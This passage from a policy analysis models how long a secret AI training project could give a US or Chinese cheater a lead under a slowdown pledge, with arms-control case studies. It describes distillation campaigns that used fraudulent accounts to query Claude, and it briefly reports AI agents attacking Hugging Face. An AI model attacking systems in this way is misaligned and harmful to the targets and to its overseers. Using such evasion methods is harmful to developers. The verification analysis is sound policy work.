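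By autumn the estimates were back near their old range. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 23 October and scored 162 on Epoch's index. A commenter under *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the first model to exceed that score, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, had come out exactly six months earlier. In November, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the American lead was six to nine months.

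Other sources, including Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), say that the gap has nearly closed, partly because they measure it in percentages. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) gives the Stanford figure, a 2.7% lead for Anthropic's best model in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3% in October. But a small percentage can represent a long time. Edwards and Emberson's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on Epoch's index, about 5% of GPT-5's score of 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so a follower improving at that pace would need about seven months to gain 8 points. This is longer than four months because progress comes in jumps, and a closed model may have passed the open model's score only recently but by a wide margin.

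Benchmark scores may also make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are. The AI researcher who writes as gleech raises the possibility that Chinese models cope less well with tasks unlike those they have trained on. A lag of six to eight months therefore seems a better guess for late 2026 than a few weeks.

### Why an old capability gets cheap

The price of using a given level of ability falls quickly too. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been dropping about 13-fold a year, though the rate varies widely between tests. A score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from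 about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Models with a given level of ability also get smaller. The best open models that fit on a home computer's graphics chip lag the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

At the average rate, work that costs a government $13 million with this year's models will cost $1 million with next year's. That makes it cheap for a faithful state to use an ability once its developers know how to produce it. The cheater benefits too, since it could run 13 times as many copies of its hidden model for the same money. Epoch's 13-fold figure is about running models, not training them. If better methods also reduce the computing power needed for training, a training run that once had to exceed the cap might later fit under it, and the faithful state could partly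 catch up without breaking its promise.

### How distillation works

Distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the most disputed explanation for China's speed. It usually goes like this:

1. The copier gets access to the stronger model, known as the teacher, through the paid service that lets outside software send it questions.
2. It writes thousands of prompts aimed at the skill it wants, such as repairing a large program in many steps.
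3. It collects the answers, with the teacher's reasoning if possible, and discards the bad ones.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to produce similar answers.

The copier can also use the teacher to invent practice tasks or grade the student's attempts. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that none of this is distillation in the original technical sense, which requires information about the teacher's internal predictions. Paid services don't reveal that information, so the student learns only from finished text.

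A few thousand answers from a leading model can still be very useful to a small project. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and turned them into 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which describes the project, reports that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller, cheaper model. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and the copier still needs advanced chips. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) considers it an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but far from the main source of Chinese progress.

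Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The developers concentrated on coding, the use of software tools and reasoning through long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

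Anthropic says that rapid Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on such copying. It has an interest in saying so, because it sells the copied models and cites the campaigns as a reason for tighter chip controls. Its figures show that DeepSeek, the best known of the three, made only about 1% of the exchanges. DeepSeek may still have gained a lot from them, given what the Shanghai researchers did with 5,000 answers.

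OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors, and both have tightened their defences. In July, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some of this copying could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against real theft, but they made no concrete commitments. In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, an American official familiar with the meeting said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives their view some support, since DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction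 of the computing power.

Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but has not done so, partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). New American restrictions on renting chips abroad could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. As a rough estimate, losing access to a stronger model for distillation seems to delay a developer by months, but probably not years. Z.AI has meanwhile released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size.

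### Papers, people and stolen weights

Knowledge also spreads in both directions through published research. According to mtslive's *America First*, Chinese developers pioneered several techniques that American companies now use in the basic design of their models. Engineers who change jobs also take knowledge with them, such as which expensive experiments failed. Wang notes that high pay and plentiful computing power draw many Chinese researchers to the United States. Some later return home, and *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists these returnees and espionage among the ways China gains AI ability from the United States.

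Theft could erase a lead fastest. A model's weights, the parameters it has learned, are stored as computer files, and anyone who copies them has the whole model without having to train it. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal most of it overnight, and says that the leading companies are not on course to keep out a determined state. In July the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) uses the incident to argue that government hackers would find the job easy. Taking over employees' accounts falls short of stealing the weights, but an intelligence service has far more resources than a start-up.

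### A model that outsiders cannot question

A secret project would close most of these channels. Its managers would sell no access, publish no papers, and could stop staff from leaving for a rival. MiniMax was able to turn to Anthropic's new model within 24 hours only because Anthropic was selling access to it.

Theft would still be possible, though the faithful state would first have to learn that the project existed and where it kept its files. A government project might also guard its files better than a company with millions of customers does. The other route is independent discovery, as with the cryptographic weaknesses, but Anthropic and OpenAI each had an advanced unreleased model to work with, and a state obeying a training cap would not.

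The measured lags are therefore weak evidence about hidden models. They run from one public release to another, so they leave out any time a model spends inside the company that built it. They also include whatever the follower gained by copying. There are no measurements for a Chinese lead, because China has not led on Epoch's index since 2023. Nobody knows how long American developers would take to catch up with a Chinese model they had never seen.

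Outsiders can also fail to notice a lead. In September 2026, JS Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch, said in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026) that he didn't think people at OpenAI or Anthropic were seeing something specific, hidden from the public, that warranted much more alarm. He stressed that he lacked full information. Weeks later, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled.

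Leakage also helps the cheater. A faithful state that keeps selling its permitted models and publishing its research gives its rival something to copy and gets nothing back from the hidden project. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) treats leakage as a reason for American companies to slow down, since Chinese ones would then have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. That is a good argument as long as the cheater is behind. Copying the faithful state's models can bring a cheater up to the cap, but once its own models are better, it has much less to learn from copying. Above the cap, the cheater would have to rely mainly on its own work, although its engineers could still use the faithful state's models to write code.

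A secret breach would hurt China and the United States differently. If the United States cheated, Chinese developers could no longer learn from its leading models as they have been doing, while American developers could still download China's open-weight models. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* suggests that open-weight models may be easier to distil from than closed ones. If China cheated, its developers could distil from American models until their own reached the cap, and the United States would discover the breach only when it found the secret project.

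### The same model, released and hidden

Suppose both states have reached a training cap and one of them secretly begins a larger run in month 0. The model is ready in month 3. In one scenario, the cheater releases it at once. In the other, it keeps the model hidden, and the faithful state finds the project in month 7 and takes two more months to decide what to do. In both cases, the faithful state's developers need three months to restart their large training runs. They then need another seven months, Epoch's average lag, to match the model if they can copy from it, or ten if they can't. The three months added for not being able to copy are a guess, based loosely on Z.AI's delay.

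| | Released model | Secret model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheater finishes the model | Month 3 | Month 3 |
| Faithful state decides to leave the cap | Month 3 | Month 9 |
| Its large training runs restart | Month 6 | Month 12 |
| It has an equal model | Month 13 | Month 22 |
| Length of the lead | 10 months | 19 months |

Hiding the model adds nine months to the lead, six because the faithful state discovers the project late and three because it has nothing to copy. In this example, better intelligence would therefore help the faithful state more than better access. But if its spies could copy the weights as soon as they found the project in month 7, the lead would last only four months, less than if the cheater had released the model.

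The cap causes only part of the 19-month lag if the faithful state would have been behind anyway. A country that would have trailed by seven months in an open race, as China has on average, loses 12 months by keeping its promise. But the model it builds by month 22 only equals the cheater's first one, and the cheater will have spent those 19 months building successors, perhaps with the hidden model's help.

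### Evidence on how long secret leads last

The most useful evidence would be the date an internal model first passed a given test, which companies rarely publish. If developers gave a trusted evaluator such as METR that date and the release date, researchers could measure the lag between internal models as well as public ones. They could also check whether a rival had reached the same level before the release, when it had nothing to copy.

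The campaign against distillation may provide more evidence on how fast a lead leaks away. If it works, the lag should grow more for companies that relied heavily on American models than for those that did not. Researchers would have to separate the campaign's effect from that of the American rule on overseas chips, which came into force on 19 November and could slow the same companies.

The closest thing to a real test of how long a secret lead lasts is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic kept from Chinese organisations. Kimi K3 was released just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and American and British testers found it still well behind the newest leading models on cyber tasks. Chinese developers have since had some chance to learn from Fable, the public version of Mythos, and they have known since April that such a model was possible. The time they take to match Mythos at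 finding and exploiting software flaws would therefore be a low estimate of the time they would need to match a model whose existence was secret. IFP forecasts that China will match Mythos by the end of 2026, which implies a lag of under nine months.

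## Training restraints and how far a hidden project could get

The faithful state's loss depends on how large the secret lead was to begin with, as well as how long it lasts. A hidden project has limited chips, people and time, and what it can gain from them depends partly on what the pledge forbids. Many Americans now talk of "pacing" AI development, but Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what this means or how a government would carry it out.

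Four kinds of restraint are under discussion:

- A computing cap limits either the size of a single training run or the total computing power a developer may spend on AI research.
- A pause stops work on more capable models altogether.
- A limit on automated research restricts how far AI may build its own successors.
- A waiting period delays the use of each new model in developing the next.

Even people who want a slowdown disagree about whether to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to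 negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, the United States would resume if China seemed determined to race regardless, but only as fast as it had to to avoid losing.

IFP would make limits on automated research depend on whether AI had crossed certain thresholds. The government would specify which activities carry severe risks and set a threshold for each. Once AI crossed one, companies would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research or into deploying existing AI more widely.

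Amodei's more specific proposal is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). The effect is modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. In Lifland's own runs, a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

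These figures give a rough idea of what a faithful state would lose by waiting while its rival secretly did not. If the faithful state had been on course to reach superintelligence seven months before its rival, a 60-day wait would cut its lead to about three months. If it had been seven months behind, it would end up about 11 months behind. A pause is more dangerous because the loss grows for as long as the cheating lasts.

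### What the American companies did

American companies slowed some of their work in 2026 without a matching promise from China. The clearest pauses came before anyone had announced a general slowdown. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Each company set its own terms in response to particular accidents.

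The September slowdown consisted mostly of statements. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) on September 12, and by that evening Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had endorsed its direction. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that they had not agreed on what "slow" meant. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic did commit to giving outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

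Anthropic took more concrete steps in November. It delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that it also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to work such as alignment (making AI behave as people intend). It adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers hopelessly inadequate. By Gould and Bostock's calculation, a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, or about a sixth of a seven-month lead.

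Anthropic's six-week delay has done the company little known harm so far. Lifland's modelling suggests that it will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The company had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut 11 days earlier, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its chips may not have sat idle either. A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time for later stages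 of their training.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks may be substantial in competition between American companies, but the episode shows little about how far a strict cap would set the country back. China also wasn't cheating, because it had made no promise.

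In September, Amodei argued that democracies could slow down alone only to a limited extent, because Chinese projects would overtake American companies if those companies gave up more time than their lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. Such an agreement would raise the problem of hidden projects.

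### Chips, efficiency and time

A secret Chinese project would have much less computing power to draw on than an American one. In November, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. Comparing two sites gives a sense of scale but doesn't measure the gap between the two countries.

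Chips alone do not determine how fast a project advances. In Cotra's model, which gives labour and computing power equal weight, a project with as many researchers as an open developer but only a share s of its computing power would make discoveries √s times as fast. If e is its efficiency compared with the open developer, and t is the exposure time in months, its gain is

g = e × √s × t,

measured in months of progress at the pace leading developers kept before the pledge. The table gives the gain after 12 months.

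| Share of an open developer's computing power | Gain at full efficiency | Gain at half efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 months | 0.6 months |
| 7% | 3.2 months | 1.6 months |
| 25% | 6 months | 3 months |
| 100% | 12 months | 6 months |

The 7% row would apply to a hidden project the size of Horinger, compared with a developer that has all of Colossus 2. Half efficiency may be more realistic, because a secret project can tell fewer people what it is doing and, if it cannot obtain more chips, misses the part of normal progress that comes from adding computing power. But it can start from published methods.

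Very large training runs would be especially hard for the hidden project. With 7% of the open developer's computing power, it would need more than 14 months to do a run that takes the open developer one month. But a stricter cap on training runs is easier for a small secret project to break. If the cap were a tenth the size of that run, the hidden project could reach it in about six weeks.

In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in huge data centres, and the records of chip designers and manufacturers would help to find the rest. New chips would go only to licensed customers, with inspectors monitoring the process. The group also estimates that, if American enforcement were competent, a skilled Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without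 the United States getting unambiguous evidence.

Suppose an open developer would otherwise devote a tenth of the world's AI computing power to research. A project within the group's range would have between 1% and 14% as much, and would gain between 1.2 and 4.5 months in a year at full efficiency. These numbers are encouraging for a faithful state, but they depend on licensing and inspection that do not exist yet. Under a bare promise, a cheater could do forbidden work in a data centre that everyone knows about, and might not need a secret building.

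The exposure time is harder to estimate. The group's range describes what China could hide without giving clear proof, so even a small project might run for years. In the group's scenario, a hidden project has computing power equal to about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 0.25% of a world total of about 200 million. That is 2.5% of what the imaginary open developer uses. The project would gain less than two months in its first year but about nine and a half months over five years.

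IFP wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring another country's computing power without its help, which would help to find secret sites. It also wants government and industry to build a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify, which could show how to check known sites. Neither would necessarily reveal a breach of a waiting period, because breaking one takes no extra chips and might leave evidence only in a company's own records. Amodei therefore regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any slowdown. But each government would have to trust the evaluators inside the other country's companies.

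The choice of restraint also affects how much a hidden project can take from legal research. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public. Its plan lets computing power grow but tightly limits new methods because methods, unlike chips, can spread to a secret project. A large legal stock of chips also makes any hidden stock relatively small. If governments dismantled chip production instead, 100,000 hidden chips could matter much more.

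Tom Davidson has criticised the plan for piling up "dry tinder", meaning chips that developers could quickly turn to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. A faithful state could also use those chips to recover after discovering a breach.

### A seven-month lead and a year of cheating

This example illustrates why the same breach affects the two countries differently. The United States begins seven months ahead, which is Epoch's average gap. Both states promise to pause, but one secretly continues, making 0.3 months of progress each month, and the exposure time is 12 months. In the formula above, a rate of 0.3 corresponds to a fully efficient project with 9% of an open developer's computing power.

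The cheater gains 3.6 months before the other state responds. This cuts the US lead to 3.4 months if China cheats, or widens it to 10.6 months if the United States does. At this pace, a Chinese project would have to stay hidden for more than 23 months to overtake the United States.

A computing cap gives a different result because it can let the gap between the two states close. If the cap is above the level either state has reached, the leader gets there first and has to stop, and the laggard can legally catch up. Suppose the laggard has caught up before the cheating begins.

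| | Both comply | China cheats | United States cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | US ahead by 7 months | US ahead by 3.4 | US ahead by 10.6 |
| Cap that both have reached | Level | China ahead by 3.6 | US ahead by 3.6 |

In an open race, the United States would have stayed seven months ahead if both countries had kept their usual pace. If China cheats, the United States loses 3.6 months of lead by holding back under the pause and 10.6 months under the cap. Most of the 10.6 months is the lead it gave up by letting China catch up.

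Under the cap, China is better off than in an open race even if the United States cheats for a year. It trails by 3.6 months instead of seven, so its restraint loss is minus 3.4 months. On these assumptions the cap is self-standing for China, because the United States slows down so much when it hides its work. Under the pause, however, China loses 3.6 months if the United States cheats.

### When the hidden project speeds up

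All of this assumes the hidden project advances steadily. If it builds AI that does much of its research, each month of cheating can produce more progress than the last. The next table starts from the same rate of 0.3 and shows two faster paths over the pause.

| Pace of the hidden project | Gain in 12 months | If China cheats | If the United States cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3.6 months | US ahead by 3.4 | US ahead by 10.6 |
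| Doubles once, after six months | 5.4 months | US ahead by 1.6 | US ahead by 12.4 |
| Doubles every four months | 8.4 months | China ahead by 1.4 | US ahead by 15.4 |

On the fastest path, the project makes more than half of its gain in the last four months. Finding the project after eight months instead of 12 would cut the gain from 8.4 months to 3.6. Quick detection is therefore much more valuable when research accelerates, even though the early months look harmless. On this path, the cap would also no longer protect China, because China would trail a cheating United States by 8.4 months instead of seven.

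Scarce chips could prevent such a rapid acceleration. In Cotra's model, quadrupling the pace on a fixed stock of chips would take 16 times as much research labour. AI can supply that labour, but the chips it runs on are then unavailable for experiments. A secret project with plenty of computing power would avoid this problem for longer, which is another reason to worry more about a large American project than a small Chinese one.

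The leader is also closer to automating research when it starts to cheat. If both states paused in early 2027, and the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher that year was right, a hidden American project might need only months of further progress to build one. A Chinese project would first have to make up the American lead. For this reason, the group wants an agreement to begin well before research is automated. A cheater would then have to spend much of the time it risked being caught making slow progress.

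### Why Washington and Beijing face different games

Whether to cheat depends on what the extra months of lead are worth, what the cheater loses when its rival finds out, and how dangerous the hidden work is. Suppose that a month of lead is worth 1 to the cheater, and that each month of mutual restraint is worth 0.1 more than a month of open racing. The pledge is meant to last five years but collapses when the faithful state discovers the cheating after 12 months. The cheater then loses 48 months of mutual restraint, worth 4.8. A project with a steady pace gains only 3.6, so it isn't worth starting, and the pledge is an assurance game. If the project's pace doubles once, it gains 5.4, and the pledge becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Cheating is also worthwhile if the pace is steady but detection takes 24 months, because the cheater gains 7.2 and loses only 3.6.

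A pause or a strict cap is likely to be a prisoner's dilemma if a state can hide many chips, keep them hidden for years, or use them to automate research. Chip tracking and fast detection could turn it into an assurance game. Fear of an accident could do the same if it exceeded RAND's threshold from the first forbidden step.

A limit on automated research is harder to classify, because compounding progress makes cheating more tempting but also makes loss of control more likely. Whether it creates a prisoner's dilemma depends on how far each government trusts its own engineers to keep control. Breaking a 60-day waiting period would gain a state much less, perhaps two to four months, but inspectors would struggle to detect it. The waiting period may still create a prisoner's dilemma, but a faithful state would lose less if its rival cheated.

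Washington and Beijing would rank these restraints differently. A pause preserves Washington's lead, and Washington would still be ahead after a modest Chinese breach. Beijing would be agreeing to stay second, and might value the chance to catch up more than the benefit of mutual restraint. It would then be tempted to cheat, like the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model, even if Washington was not. A cap that lets China catch up is much more attractive to Beijing, but Washington would have to give up its lead and trust that China isn't hiding a project above the cap.

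Chip controls make this conflict harder to resolve. Amodei wants Washington to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The controls keep any hidden Chinese project small, which makes restraint safer for the United States. But if they also prevent China from reaching the cap, Beijing has much less reason to agree to it.

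## What past arms control violations cost the states that complied

Nobody has yet broken an AI treaty, so estimates of the losses so far rest on assumptions about how a breach would happen. Older arms control treaties provide evidence of actual losses. In each of the table's four cases, one state broke or abandoned limits on its weapons while others kept to the treaty.

| Treaty and violator | What the violator did | How long it stayed hidden | What the treaty denied the faithful states |
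|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles (1919), Germany | Designed tanks, trained pilots, kept a general staff | Up to 15 years, though the Allies knew much by 1924 | Nothing, since its arms limits covered only Germany |
| Washington (1922) and London (1930) naval treaties, Japan | Understated the size of some cruisers, then left | Years for the cruisers, but the exit was open | New battleships until 1937, and stronger Pacific bases |
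| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972), Soviet Union | Built a radar in a forbidden place | 2 to 2½ years | A nationwide missile defence |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987), Russia | Tested and deployed the 9M729 cruise missile | At least two years from the first flight test | Ground-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |

### Versailles and the price of doing nothing

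The Versailles Treaty limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned German tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Koch, Scheber and Guthe, who are sceptical of arms control, describe in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) how Germany evaded these rules. The treaty abolished the General Staff, but the army immediately re-created it as the "Troops Office". From 1925 the arms maker Krupp designed tanks that it called tractors. Almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret base in the Soviet Union, and by 1934 the parts for 12 submarines were ready for assembly.

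Germany's violations gave it skilled people and tested designs. These did not make it dangerous in the 1920s, but they allowed Hitler to expand the army quickly. In March 1935 he renounced the treaty limits and announced an army of 500,000.

The Treaty of Versailles did not limit British or French arms, so Britain and France lost nothing through restraint. Their inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Germany, although German liaison officers usually gave advance warning of surprise visits. In December 1924 the inspectors reported that Germany had rebuilt its General Staff, was training volunteers and had more weapons than the treaty allowed. The Allies still left the northern Rhineland 13 months later, and they disbanded the inspectorate in early 1927 with most of the problems unresolved.

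Threats to occupy German territory produced at least partial compliance in 1920 and 1921, but Britain and France rarely agreed for long on making them. Many in Britain thought the treaty too harsh, and by 1925 even France was tired of enforcing it. In March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland, which the treaty had demilitarised, and Britain and France only protested. Koch and colleagues report that historians agree French or British forces could have driven them out quickly. War followed three and a half years later. The Allies never discovered some of the violations, including the "tractors", but most of their loss came from failing to act on the violations they knew about.

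### Whether the naval treaties favoured Japan

The R Street Institute argues that the naval treaties made competition favour the state willing to defect. The Washington treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, with no ship above 35,000 tons. The London treaty extended the limits to smaller warships and prolonged a halt in battleship building until the end of 1936.

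Japan cheated secretly by declaring its Mogami-class cruisers as 8,500-ton ships when they were much heavier. But it left the naval treaties openly. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would no longer accept the limits after 1936, so its rivals had two years' warning.

The United States began its first new battleship, *North Carolina*, in October 1937, and Japan began *Yamato* a few days later. The American ship entered service eight months before the Japanese one. *Yamato* was far larger, at about 64,000 tons, while the Americans had designed their ship around the old treaty limit. R Street is partly right, since years of planning under the treaty left the United States with smaller ships.

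Japan kept *Yamato*'s size secret, and in early 1938 it refused to say how large its new battleships were. The United States, Britain and France had kept to a 35,000-ton limit among themselves, but Japan's refusal was reason enough for them to raise it to 45,000 tons without uncovering the secret.

Japan then lost the building race. The treaty had allowed it three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage, but between 1941 and 1944 it commissioned two new battleships while the United States commissioned ten. Leaving a treaty helps a state only if it can build faster than its rivals, and Japan's economy was much smaller than America's. The United States has far more computing power for AI than China, so on this point China has more reason to fear that its rival will openly leave the pledge.

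Tight budgets also caused some of the American weakness that R Street attributes to the treaties. The US Navy spent years below its permitted strength in cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and Congress did not authorise enough ships to reach it until 1934. The Washington treaty stopped the United States from strengthening its bases on Guam and in the Philippines, both of which Japan captured within six months of attacking Pearl Harbor. But Congress refused money for Guam in 1939, more than two years after the ban lapsed. The treaties did the United States some harm, but they did not favour Japan overall.

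### A radar the size of a pyramid

The ABM Treaty banned nationwide missile defences. A state might stockpile interceptors in secret, but the large radars that would guide them took five to seven years to build and were hard to hide. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory and facing outwards, so that they could not track missiles flying over it.

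In July 1983 American analysts found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 760 km from the nearest border. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier. One of the buildings was to be 86 metres high, and the site was easy to see by satellite, but Koch and colleagues think American intelligence had no reason to prioritise searching that region.

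American officials disagreed about the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar. The Defense Department warned that it could become part of a nationwide defence, while CIA officials thought it could give early warning of an American attack, according to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986). The Center's analysts also judged it an early-warning radar, partly because its antennas were tilted at the same angle as those of other early-warning radars. Podvig and Woolf conclude in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (2019) that it was unsuitable for guiding interceptors. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), two former Soviet experts say that Moscow chose the site mainly to save money, because building on a legal site in the far north would have been extremely difficult.

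The Soviet Union gained nothing from the radar, which never entered service. The Soviets stopped building it in October 1988 and agreed in September 1989 to dismantle it. A month later, Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze publicly admitted the violation, the Los Angeles Times reported (*Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, 1989).

The United States had no losses to recover when the Soviet Union violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk. The treaty allowed the United States one missile defence site, in North Dakota, but Congress voted to close it in October 1975, the day after it became fully operational. In the 1980s the treaty conflicted with President Ronald Reagan's plan for a national missile defence. The radar did not worsen that conflict, and Podvig and Woolf note that the violation gave Reagan an argument against the plan's opponents.

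### The 9M729 and a slow American response

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. On-site inspections ended in 2001. The U.S. State Department (2018) said Russia began flight-testing the 9M729 missile in 2008.

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, explains how Russia disguised its tests of the 9M729 missile. The treaty let a state test a long-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if it didn't intend to base the missile on land. Russia flew the 9M729 beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal unless an observer knew that both launchers had fired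 the same missile.

The United States learned of the violation after 2010, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020). It raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and made it public in 2014. Reuters' *US believes Russia deployed new missile in treaty violation* (2017) reported that Russia had two battalions of the missiles by February 2017. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. The exposure time, from the first flight test to the American withdrawal, was about 11 years. Most of that time passed after the United States found the breach.

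Russia denied all the accusations. Podvig and Woolf think the United States made the dispute harder to settle by not naming the missile publicly until late 2017 and by never releasing its evidence that the missiles from the two launchers were identical.

Russia gained a weapon it has since used. According to The Jerusalem Post, Ukraine's foreign minister and other sources said in October 2025 that Russia had fired the 9M729 missile at Ukraine 25 times, and prosecutors said one had flown more than 1,200 km.

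The American loss is harder to estimate. The INF Treaty did not ban missiles on ships and aircraft, so the United States could still threaten many of the same targets. It tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after leaving the treaty but did not deploy a launcher for such missiles abroad until April 2024, nearly five years later. The treaty caused some of this delay because it banned flight tests and production, but it allowed research, and the United States could have withdrawn earlier. The United States was also at a disadvantage unrelated to Russian cheating, since China had never signed the treaty and could build such missiles freely.

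### When a violation matters

American negotiators knew they could not catch every breach. They aimed to detect any militarily significant violation, meaning one large enough to change the military balance before the faithful state could respond. Paul Nitze, who had advised Reagan on arms control, told the Senate in 1988 that the INF Treaty gave him "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the United States would detect such a violation. He thought the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for any length of time without the United States getting some sign of it. In Nitze's best-known definition, verification is effective if it reveals a militarily significant violation early enough for the faithful state to deny the cheater its benefit.

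The Krasnoyarsk radar was not militarily significant by this standard. The 9M729 is a closer case, because about nine years passed between its first flight test and the report of two battalions. The United States had time to prepare a response but used little of it.

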